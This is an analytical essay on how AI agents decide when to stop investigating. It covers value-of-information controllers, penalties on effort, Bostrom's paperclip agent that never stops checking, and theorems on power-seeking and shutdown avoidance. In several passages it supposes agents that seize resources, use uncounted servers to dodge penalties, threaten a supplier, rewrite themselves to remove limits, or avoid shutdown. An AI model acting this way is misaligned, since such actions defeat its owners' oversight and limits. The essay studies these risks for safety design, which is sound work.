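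Fang and colleagues call this score a value of information but state that it is not a "Bayesian posterior value". The controller combines measured features using weights fixed in advance, rather than averaging over the possible results of a search. They prove in an appendix that the score ranks options in the same order as a one-step calculation would, provided its errors are small compared with the differences between the options.

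The controller had very small budgets, from one tool call and 100 tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. With Qwen3-32B, it scored best or tied for best in 9 of 16 combinations of question set and budget. It beat BATS in 10 of the 16, though BATS was often stronger with the larger budgets.

Removing the budget penalty lowered the controller's score most. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, the full controller averaged 0.52 across the four question sets and the plain tree search averaged 0.41. Without the penalty, the controller scored 0.38. Removing any one of the other three parts lowered its score to between 0.40 and 0.41, so every part seems to be needed for any gain over the plain tree search. The weights may have been chosen to work together. Runs that exceeded a limit counted as failures, so the penalty may have helped partly by preventing overruns.

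The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Based on the scores in this experiment, the gains over the plain tree search are 15% to 40%, but they are only 6% to 18% in a second analysis in the paper, apparently of the same setting.

### A ledger of possible causes

Explicit probabilities are easier to maintain when the possible explanations are known in advance. Liu and Wang (2026) studied agents that investigate computer security alerts. A burst of failed logins, for example, might come from an attack, a faulty setting or an authorised test. Their program, HESP, tracks nine possible causes, including "other", and starts by giving each the same probability. After every check, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using tables of how often each check gives each result under each cause.

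HESP chooses the check with the highest expected information gain per unit of cost. It measures this gain in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. It can end an investigation once one cause has a probability of at least 80% and a current observation supports that cause.

In one case, an administration page was exposed to the public internet. The language model working with HESP, Llama 3.1 8B, proposed reading the login records, with an expected yield of 0.51 bits per unit of cost. HESP instead looked up where the traffic came from, with an expected yield of 1.74 bits per unit. That check and the next one found nothing unusual, which left three causes at about 33% each. The third check found the exposed page and raised its probability to 97%. HESP then stopped, having used 3 of its 10 units. When the model had to decide for itself when to stop, it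 saw the same evidence but continued until it had used the whole budget.

The model never chose to stop in any of its 3,389 decisions in one of the studies, even when one cause had a probability above 99.9%. Liu and Wang therefore tested the choice of checks and the decision to stop separately. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent named the right cause and cited direct evidence for it:

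| Who chooses the checks | Who can stop | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 8% | 0% | 89% |
| Model | Model or HESP | 69% | 86% | 89% |
| HESP | Model | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| HESP | Model or HESP | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The Llama 8B model mainly lacked a stopping rule, while the similarly sized Qwen model also chose poor checks. HESP without a language model also solved 92% of cases, at the same average cost of 2.3 units. With the same stopping rule, running the checks in a fixed order solved 85% of cases, and random order solved 75%. Choosing checks well therefore helped, but a simple stopping rule was enough for most cases.

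In the remaining 8%, HESP correctly identified an attack by ruling out the alternatives, but this counted as a failure because it had no direct evidence. The strongest models waited for direct evidence and solved every case, but used two to four times as many units.

HESP's probabilities came from running every check on cases with known causes. When language models wrote the probability tables instead, the share of solved cases dropped to 7% for the smallest model and 38% for the two larger ones. An agent can apparently make good use of probabilities that it could not have estimated accurately itself.

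Information gain, like the reward in Cheng and Huan's experiments, doesn't depend on what the agent will do with the answer. Two of the possible causes, an authorised scan and a false alarm, are harmless. If only these two remained, telling them apart would yield one bit of information, but a security team might close the alert in either case. The 80% threshold is also the same for every cause, although dismissing a real attack usually does more harm than investigating a false alarm.

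*Cognitive Friction* (2026) found that a stopping rule alone achieved much less. Its agents incur a larger penalty for consulting a source when the source is busy and when time is short. In one simulated environment, choosing sources and stopping times together gained 36 points on a measure of resource use over agents that chose greedily. Better stopping rules alone gained at most 4. These results probably differ from the HESP results because the agents had different weaknesses. Llama 3.1 8B usually found the right evidence but failed to act on it, whereas an agent that keeps consulting slow, uninformative sources will do badly no matter when it stops.

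### Deciding when to ask a person

An agent can sometimes settle a question by asking its user, but this takes the user's time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard formula to the choice between asking and acting. The language model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and drafts several questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each question, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how each would change the best action. The agent then subtracts a penalty per question from these values and asks the question with the highest result. If no question is worth more than its penalty, the agent acts.

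Many agents ask a question whenever their confidence is below a threshold, which ignores how much is at stake. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of an answer, and a question costing 0.5 would reveal the correct one. If a correct answer is worth 1, the question is worth 0.2 and the agent should not ask. If a correct answer is worth 10, the question is worth 2 and the agent should ask. An agent with a 90% threshold would ask in both cases.

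Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. In one low-cost condition that combined animal guessing and diagnosis, it earned 23% more than the best confidence threshold.

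Someone has to decide what a correct answer is worth and how much a question burdens the user, although the paper calls the method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold. The method also relies on the model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model will ask too few questions. Like any one-step rule, it can miss a pair of questions that would be useful together.

### How much of the gain comes from the value of information?

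Most of these designs use only part of the theory:

| Study | Source of the probabilities | Counts what an outcome is worth? | How cost affects the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The model's judgement | No | Through instructions for each budget level |
| *Calibrate-Then-Act* | Past cases | Yes | Each check reduces the reward |
| Li and colleagues | None, only scores | No | Shifts work to the best branch |
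| Fang and colleagues | None, only scores | No | Lowers the score of each option |
| Liu and Wang | Past cases | No | Divides the information gain |
| Dong and colleagues | The model's estimates | Yes | Subtracted from the value |

Only *Calibrate-Then-Act* and the method of Dong and colleagues have the agent compare the expected benefit of a check with its cost. The first raised the reward by about 3.5% in its two realistic tasks, and the second mostly matched or beat carefully tuned thresholds. Some of the larger improvements, such as the 18.6-point gain in software repair, came from simply showing the agent its budget.

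The tasks and comparisons differ, so these figures don't show that the simpler methods are better. A direct test would keep the budget and the penalty the same and replace a rough score with a calculated value of information. The closest experiment, in the HESP study, kept the stopping rule the same and compared checks ranked by information gain with random ones. Each of the five models solved 17 to 21 percentage points more cases with the ranked checks, but the ranking didn't account for the stakes.

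Penalizing an agent for the work it does comes closer to the theory when the agent also predicts the benefit of continuing. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) trains a small controller to decide when a language model should stop reasoning. The controller's reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for every token. It first learns to predict outcomes from the model's internal state, independently of the penalty, and then learns when to stop at a given penalty. An operator who changes the penalty can therefore keep the predictions and retrain only the stopping decision. Without such predictions, a penalty makes an agent do less work on every lead, including those that warrant more.

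Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help. In the first HESP study, having the program choose the checks raised the success rate by 89 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model, 25 for the middle one and 11 for the largest. Fang and colleagues also had mixed results with their largest model.

However, *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) still found gains with three frontier models. Its agent treats choosing what to work on next as a separate task. In every comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks, it beat agents that made this choice while working. It also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work.

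*TRIAGE* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks usually test only one part of planning under a budget, such as confidence in a single answer or the length of a single attempt. An agent with many problems must also decide which to attempt, in what order, and how much of the budget to give each.

These experiments also provide little evidence about leads that are entirely false. In BATS, the checker's instructions state that an answer is believed to exist, and the final selection step is not allowed to choose "None". In the HESP tests, the true cause was always one of the eight named in the program. An agent looking for the imaginary contact list in the AI Village would have had neither advantage. Researchers could test how agents handle false leads by mixing questions that have answers with questions that don't, and penalizing agents for wrong answers as well as for wasted calls.

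## Could an agent go on checking a finished task for ever?

An agent that has finished a task has one lead left, the possibility that it failed without noticing. The software-repair agents described earlier kept working after a correct repair, but they eventually stopped. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a much more capable agent might never stop.

### The 32 paperclips

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, and to correct any mistakes. It could then run a second batch of tests, and a third. Each batch would be much less useful than the one before, but the agent would keep testing and acquire more resources to do so.

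The argument depends on five premises:

- The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility is 1 if it has made the paperclips and 0 if it hasn't. Its expected utility is therefore the probability that it has succeeded.
- This probability never reaches 1.
- There is always another test that, together with a repair if the test finds a fault, would raise the probability a little.
- Extra resources allow more tests or better ones.
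- Testing has no cost that matters to the agent, and no other action has a higher expected utility.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence can make the agent certain of success only if the agent could not have seen that evidence after a failure. A camera image of 32 paperclips doesn't meet this standard, because the camera may be faulty.

The argument depends on the repair. A test alone doesn't change the probability of success on average, since a pass raises it and a fail lowers it. Like any free evidence, the test is worth something only if some result would change what the agent does next. If the agent had no wire left and no way of getting more, it would gain nothing by recounting the paperclips.

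An agent that keeps photographing the same paperclips with the same camera soon learns nothing new. To reduce its remaining doubt, it needs more resources, either different instruments or more computing power to work out how it might be mistaken.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom changes the goal to making a million paperclips and adds that the agent may have hallucinated making them or have false memories. According to a summary of the book published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, he argues that a sensible Bayesian agent would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed. It would therefore keep making paperclips, and might build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it could have gone wrong. This doubt is harder to remove than doubt about a camera, because the agent has to rely on the perception and memory it distrusts to interpret every test result.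 The agents in the AI Village made the opposite mistake when they were too sure of a contact list that didn't exist.

Most of these premises also apply to people. Nobody can be completely certain of having locked the front door, and going back to check would slightly raise the probability that it is locked. People leave anyway because they want the time for other things. Bostrom's agent has no such reason to stop. He states this as a condition when he writes that it would pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Without that condition, the other premises don't imply that the agent goes on checking for ever.

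### Four checks

Suppose the finished task is worth 1, and the chance of an undetected error is 1%. Each check, including any repair, removes 90% of the remaining risk and uses resources worth a millionth of the task's value.

| Checks already made | Remaining risk | Gain from one more check | Price of one more check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 0.009 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.000001 |
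| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000009 | 0.000001 |

The fourth check is worth nine times its price, but the fifth is worth slightly less than its price, so the agent stops after four. If the price were a million times lower, the agent would still stop after ten. At the original price, but with an initial risk of 50% instead of 1%, it would stop after six. A designer can therefore set the price far too high or too low and still get an agent that stops soon.

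If nothing is deducted for each check, the agent never stops checking. All the checks after the fourth are together worth only a millionth of the task's value, but each one still adds something. No number of checks is best, because one more would always be better.

Checking can have drawbacks even if the designer builds in no penalty for it. If another job is waiting, each check delays it. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the finished work, the agent will again stop after about four checks. Seizing resources to make better checks could also provoke people to resist, which may well endanger the paperclips more than a counting error would.

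Bostrom's example is an extreme case in which continuing takes almost no effort or resources. He accepts that acquiring more resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that can't do it easily. But he also expects it to become easier as technology improves, which could make expansion worthwhile even if the extra resources added very little. If a designer relies only on the natural difficulty of continuing to limit an agent, that limit may therefore weaken as agents become more capable.

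An agent might also try to evade a penalty that its designers have set on computation or energy. *On Regularised Utility Functions* (2019) warns that a superintelligent system could move its thinking to a medium that doesn't technically count as computation, or invent a computer that uses almost no energy. But it argues that these inventions would themselves take immense resources, and the existing penalty would apply to those.

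The paperclip example supports this reply. The agent loses 0.000004 to the penalty on its four checks and accepts a remaining risk worth 0.000001. Unlimited checking without a penalty would therefore gain it only 0.000005, so it would give up no more than the penalty for five checks to find a way around the penalty. The reply is weaker if the agent finds a loophole that someone else left open, such as a server whose use nobody counts, because it could then avoid the penalty without having to devise a workaround.

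A price on checks also does little to stop an agent that doesn't learn from them. If it loses its record of every check, it will still estimate the risk at 1% each time, the next check will always appear to be worth 9,000 times its price, and only a cap will stop it.

### Accepting a high enough probability

Another possible repair is to let the agent treat any plan as satisfactory if its probability of success is above some threshold, say 0.95, and stop there. Limiting the number of paperclips that have value isn't enough, because the agent in Bostrom's argument already gains nothing from a thirty-third. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same point with an agent that has to paint one car pink. That agent still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with a probability of 0.999.

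An agent can stop at a 95% threshold without being certain that it really is 95% certain. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that the agent's probability only has to be above 0.95, and the agent doesn't have to know that it is. A line of code can compare the probability with the threshold and end the run. In the same way, a thermostat switches off the heating at 20 degrees without checking that its thermometer is accurate.

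One reader of the post pointed out that an agent whose goal is to be 95% certain can achieve it by tampering with its own estimate, and has a reason to worry about whether the estimate is correct. If the rule is instead a separate line of code, an agent that can rewrite its program may remove the line, because it prevents the agent from doing better at its actual goal.

A threshold also doesn't determine how the agent reaches it. A plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success is above 0.95 too, and so is any destructive plan that is likely enough to work. According to IEET's summary, Bostrom objects that nothing guarantees the agent would choose a method people find natural.

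The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficing agent can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the expected utility is at least as high if the agent becomes a maximiser as if it remains a satisficer. If the task is complicated and the agent can rewrite itself simply, the rewrite may be the easier way to meet the target.

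A reader of Armstrong's post supplied an example in which the rewrite is the only way. Sally, who is satisfied with an expected nine paperclips, is a contestant on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can accept nine or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is

(½ × 8) + (½ × 9) = 8.5,

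which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and get ten, for an expected total of 9. She therefore meets her target only if she becomes a maximiser before the toss.

The example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole plan beforehand, she could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting herself, though she would then behave just like a maximiser. If paperclips beyond the ninth were worth nothing to her, both ways of playing would be worth 8.5 and she would have no reason to rewrite herself. But she would then be maximising a utility with an upper limit, as the agent with the 32 paperclips does.

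The title of Armstrong's post is also too strong as a general claim. A satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no reason to become a maximiser, although nothing in its goal prevents it. Arbital describes such an agent as approving of its current way of thinking, but also of others. It could therefore stop being mild through an arbitrary choice. For example, it might build a helper program and make it a maximiser if that were just as easy.

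Arbital discusses one idea for restricting the choice, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Roughly, this agent considers what might happen if it did nothing, and aims for a random outcome from the best 1% of those possibilities instead of the very best. An extremely improbable outcome can become at most 100 times more probable, so the agent will rarely do anything bizarre. But if every good outcome was very improbable to begin with, the agent will probably miss those too.

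### A penalty on time

Linda Linsefors, another AI safety researcher, proposed charging the agent for time. The agent chooses a plan and a finishing time *T* to maximise

*U*(*T*) − λ*T*,

where *U*(*T*) is the utility of the state of the world at time *T* and λ is the price of a unit of time. Utility has to lie between a minimum *U*min and a maximum *U*max. Finishing at once is worth at least *U*min, while finishing at *T* is worth at most *U*max − λ*T*. The agent will therefore never choose a time longer than

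(*U*max − *U*min)/λ.

If utility ranges from 0 to 1 and each hour of work subtracts 0.001, the agent will work for at most 1,000 hours. It will usually stop much sooner. If each check on the paperclips takes an hour, the first adds 0.009 but the second would add only 0.0009, so the agent stops after one.

Linsefors chose physical time partly because it is hard to avoid. An agent can reduce its own computation by giving its work to a thousand other programs, but physical time still passes. However, the penalty also encourages the agent to finish quickly by any means. If the wire normally takes two weeks to be delivered, an agent with no other constraints might threaten the supplier to get it sooner.

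A more fundamental difficulty appears once the finishing time has passed. Suppose the agent gives a probability *q* to the possibility that *T* has not arrived yet. If it has arrived, nothing the agent does now can affect its score, so the expected utility of any action is

*q* × (utility of the action if *T* is still to come) + (1 − *q*) × (a constant).

The constant is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent therefore acts as if *T* were still to come, even if *q* is one in a billion. Linsefors expected its behaviour to become stranger as *q* shrinks, because it would be acting only for the increasingly unlikely worlds in which its clock is wrong.

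She suggested rewarding the agent for being switched off at time *T*, but could not find a good definition of "switched off" that didn't rely on human judgement, because the definition would also have to cover any helpers and successors the agent had created. A penalty for each action would deal with the uncertainty about time more directly, if it applied both before and after *T*. The agent would then stop when *q* multiplied by the possible gain fell below the penalty.

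The same reasoning applies to a task with a fixed deadline. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists short time horizons among the features that might discourage an agent from building up resources. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips on the table at noon, a check at one o'clock is useless because it is too late to fix a mistake. But an agent that isn't quite sure of the time, and loses nothing by checking, would still check.

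### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

A price per check stops the paperclip agent because the task is worth only 1. Suppose instead that a purchasing agent reads a message about an extraordinary deal, which it gives one chance in a trillion of being real. If following it up costs $1, the expected gain exceeds the cost whenever the promised payoff is more than $1 trillion. In general, an agent that maximises expected value will pay a price *c* for a chance *p* of a payoff *V* whenever

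*V* > *c*/*p*.

If utility has no upper limit, then for any price and any probability above zero, some payoff is large enough to satisfy this inequality. So no fixed price can guarantee that the agent will ignore an unlikely lead.

A threshold on expected utility doesn't help either. One reader of Armstrong's post noted that an agent with a target of nine expected paperclips would be satisfied with a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is ten, but the agent will almost certainly get none.

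Evidence can end the pursuit of a single lead. In the silent search described earlier, a payoff a trillion times larger would extend the work only from 4.4 hours to about 60. But some leads can't be tested, and an agent that abandons one may find another with an even larger promised payoff.

Philosophers disagree about whether pursuing such leads is a mistake. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of exchanges, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a less than one in 10^21 chance of living another 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

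Each exchange looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A timid theory sometimes allows a person to refuse an increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when it sets no upper limit on the value of payoffs.

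*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends fanaticism, which is closely related to recklessness. One of its examples is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly save a life by distributing bed nets against malaria. The other funds research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future, and expected value theory favours it however small the chance is. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong at first but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million.

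His main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences, including that the better choice can depend on remote events that the choice doesn't affect, such as how much good happened in ancient Egypt. A bounded utility function shows how this happens. Let the utility of a total amount of good *x* be

*x*/(*x* + 100),

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. An agent can add 20 for certain or take a 10% chance of adding 1,000. If the total so far is 0, the certain gain is worth 0.167 and the gamble 0.091, so it should take the certain gain. If the total so far is 1,000, the certain gain adds only 0.0016 and the gamble adds 0.0043, so it should gamble. The agent would need to know how much good the past contained before it could choose.

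Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness conflicts with plausible principles about when one prospect is clearly better than another. It also makes an agent prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to every guaranteed finite one. Such an agent could neglect all its ordinary leads for one that merely mentions an infinite reward.

Some philosophers propose ignoring outcomes whose probability is below a certain level. This would also stop the paperclip agent, even if checking were free, once the remaining risk fell below that level. But small risks can add up. In a batch of ten million paperclips, each with a one-in-two-million chance of a defect, the chance of at least one defect is 99%. An agent that ignored chances below one in a million would ignore this risk if it considered each paperclip separately, but not if it considered the whole batch.

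Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, states the doctrine for disasters as well as benefits, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. This version brings back the problem of endless checking. If the agent believes there is no limit to how bad the consequences of an undetected error might be, a one-in-a-million risk can justify another check, however much time or compute it takes.

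### What bounded utility solves

A designer can prevent this by giving utility an upper and a lower limit. If a task can be worth at most 1, a lead with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success is worth at most a trillionth, however large the possible reward. If each check lowers utility by a millionth, the agent will ignore the lead.

This doesn't solve the problem of the 32 paperclips, where utility was already between 0 and 1. A limit on utility and a penalty for effort are both necessary, as in Linsefors's formula, where the longest running time is infinite if the range of utility is unlimited or the penalty is zero.

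The designer also has to decide where the limit should be. With the function above, an agent would refuse to give up a guaranteed million units of good for a 99.9% chance of a billion. Beckstead and Thomas describe this as timidity. It may be a tolerable fault in a coding agent but a serious one in an agent that plans public health programmes. The problem of ancient Egypt is easier for a designer than for a moral philosopher, because a designer can define utility by what the agent achieves in its own task, starting from zero, whereas a theory of how good the world is can't leave out most of the world.

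Uncertainty about the goal can undo the limit. Beckstead and Thomas consider people who are unsure which theory of value is correct and combine the theories by their expected utility. They argue that such people must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. An agent that has to infer what its owner values could have the same problem. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the owner's utility has no upper limit, a large enough promised payoff will outweigh the other 99%. The limit therefore has to apply to what the agent maximises after combining its guesses about the owner's values.

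The penalty for effort, by contrast, should have no upper limit. If a designer capped the paperclip agent's total penalty at 0.000003, the penalty for three checks, every check after the third would add nothing to the total, and the agent would never stop checking.

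## Do limits on effort restrain power-seeking?

An agent that is penalised slightly for every check will soon stop counting its 32 paperclips, but it may still take things its owner never meant it to have. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or options beyond what a task calls for. The shop's coding agent would be seeking power if it gave itself permanent control of the database server to test its lead more thoroughly. A limit on effort removes some reasons for such behaviour but not others, and a hard cap can even add a new one.

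### The instrumental convergence thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. Money, computing power, information and staying switched on would help an agent that makes paperclips as much as one that looks for new medicines. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. It assumes only that most goals are easier to achieve with more power, so an agent needn't value power for its own sake.

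Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the thesis often run together:

- Goal realisation: some things, such as money, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

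Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it. Thorstad is sure that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

### Theorems about keeping options open

The best-known mathematical support for the thesis comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad sets out in detail. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. A reward *k* steps in the future counts for only γ^*k* of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The power of a state is

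(1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable discounted total from that state − the state's own reward),

with the average taken over the reward functions that the agent might have. Turner and colleagues then compare two states, one of which offers every course that the other offers once the states have new labels. They prove that at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards make the state with more options the more powerful one as make it the less powerful one.

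Suppose an agent that hardly discounts the future can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. If we randomly assign three different rewards to the shutdown state and the two room states, the highest reward will be in the room two times out of three, and in those cases the agent will enter. If the room had 99 states, the agent would enter 99 times out of 100.

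The ranking holds at every discount factor γ, but γ determines how much an agent will give up for power. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, but could forgo reward for five steps to get resources that let it earn 2 per step from then on. This is worthwhile only if 2γ⁵ is more than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.87. Turner and colleagues conjectured that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad notes that they gave no extended argument for this.

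*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) does not use discounted rewards. Its agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. The agent's utility function is random, with no outcome favoured beforehand and every pattern of preferences possible except complete indifference. Tarsney measures the power of an option by the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could still bring about after choosing it.

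If one option allows everything that another allows and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, even at a small enough risk of a bad outcome. But if an option is larger only after relabelling, for example because it gives more control over different outcomes, Tarsney proves only that the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other.

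Free information counts as power in this sense, which Tarsney connects with Good's theorem. He accepts that these rankings rarely apply exactly, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He expects them to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### From options to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit. The theorems mainly concern whether an agent would avoid shutdown. Shutdown avoidance matters a great deal if the agent is already trying to disempower people, but it gives little reason to expect that the agent will try.

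He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that an agent could enter but never leave. The same counting argument implies that most agents would go in and spend their time on something like counting sheep. That would give designers an easy remedy, unless a sensible agent would stay out because it saw that these states are much alike. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do.

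Finally, an agent acts on the values it has, so considering reshuffled versions of those values is informative only if training could easily have produced them instead.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow takes a different approach and finds that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave more choices later, but not towards its own survival. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

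The goal realisation claim holds up fairly well against these objections, but the catastrophic goal pursuit claim remains unproven. To judge whether limits on effort help, a designer needs to know how strong the incentive to acquire resources is, which falls between the two claims.

### What resources are worth to an investigation

The incentive to seek power is bounded when an agent wants resources only to investigate a lead. This is an inference from the earlier mathematics and doesn't come from the papers on power-seeking.

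Suppose the agent will choose from a fixed list of actions after its investigation. As shown earlier, its expected utility is at least *N*, what it gets by acting at once, and at most *T*, what it would get on average if it learned the truth first. More resources can't add more than the difference, so

value of unlimited free resources for the investigation ≤ *T* − *N*,

which is the value of perfect information. For the lead with a 10% chance of being true, this is 8. If an unauthorised purchase of computing time could lead the owner to cancel a project worth 1,000, the agent should not risk it once the chance of cancellation is above 0.8%. If the agent can already run the 90% test for 2 a time, its investigation is worth 4.3 without any extra resources, so they can add at most 3.7.

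The ceiling also falls, on average, as the agent learns. One free run of the 90% test lowers it from 8 to an average of 2.6, and this drop of 5.4 equals the test's value. A positive result, however, raises the ceiling to 10.

This supports the case for limiting effort. Acquiring resources takes planning and action, so an agent penalized for effort benefits only if the gain exceeds the penalty, and the gain is often small. After its four checks, for example, the paperclip agent would turn down even unlimited checking equipment if getting it took more than a tiny effort.

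The value of perfect information limits what an agent should spend on investigating a lead, but not the resources it could use to act on the lead or to serve its other goals. Suppose a purchasing agent is certain that a supplier is underpricing a part, so that every dollar spent now saves five cents. Perfect information would be worth nothing to the agent, but borrowing a million dollars to buy the part would save $50,000.

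The ceiling can fail even within an investigation, because more computing power might reveal actions that were not on the original list and that *T* doesn't include. The ceiling also grows with the stakes, so a lead with a million times the payoff and cost could justify a million times as much risk. Like the earlier limit on spending, it is only as accurate as the agent's beliefs.

### What caps and prices give an agent reason to do

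In the earlier example, an agent divided four free hours between a strong lead and a weak one, for an expected payoff of 46.7. The shadow price of the four-hour cap was 5.8 an hour, so the agent gains from a little more time whenever it gives up less than 5.8 per hour to get it. Unlimited free hours would raise the expected payoff to 70.

Suppose the owner instead sets no cap but subtracts 5 points from the agent's score for each hour it works. The agent then works for 4.6 hours and scores 27.0 after the deduction. It would gain nothing from a larger allowance of hours, but it would gain from a smaller deduction. If each hour took off only 1 point, it would work for 11 hours and score 55.0. If it found a server whose use nobody counted, it would score 70.

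| Limit | Hours used | Agent's score | Gain from removing the cap | Gain from unlimited uncounted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 4 hours | 4 | 46.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Price of 5 an hour | 4.6 | 27.0 | none | 43.0 |
| Both | 4 | 26.7 | 0.2 | 43.3 |

A price on resources gives an agent almost no reason to raise a cap, but it gives the agent more reason than a cap does to use uncounted resources, because the agent also saves what it would have paid. An owner who uses a price therefore needs good records of everything the agent uses, including work it hands to others. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes formal resource limits that carry over when one agent delegates to another, and reports no violations of the shared budget in its delegation experiments. These limits cover agents inside the system, but not a program that someone else runs.

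Wanting more budget isn't power-seeking in itself. An agent that asks its owner for another hour is responding usefully to the shadow price, and the owner can refuse.

A cap creates no incentive if the agent never reaches it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs in which the agents could check their tokens, computing and time at any moment. Both runs used less than half of the API budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The study attributes this to a poor sense of what an agent can do in a few hours. An agent with better judgement would use more of its budget, and the cap would then matter.

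### Training an agent to stop

Developers often penalize effort during training. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes several penalties on the length of a model's answers. One method, LEASH, adjusts the penalty until the model meets a target length, raising it when answers are too long and lowering it when they are shorter. But the model doesn't necessarily take the penalty into account after training. It has learned habits that kept the penalty low, and these may not carry over to a new kind of task.

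*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained agents to adapt to a stated budget but concludes that a strict budget requires a cutoff. Each agent managed only one kind of resource, and an agent that saves only tokens may use more of another resource.

Researchers dispute whether an agent's readiness to shut down would carry over from training to unfamiliar situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that can choose to shut down in a situation it never met in training. Any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice can be changed by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for another unfamiliar state to which the agent can keep returning. The new function fits the training equally well, but if the agent gives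 enough weight to future rewards, it should now avoid shutdown. With ten such states, every reward function that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that don't. If training is equally likely to produce any of these functions, the agent will avoid shutdown at least ten times out of eleven.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake merely because they have never seen one. He argues that current models also learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. This is a good objection to the calculation, but it doesn't establish how reliably any particular model will stop.

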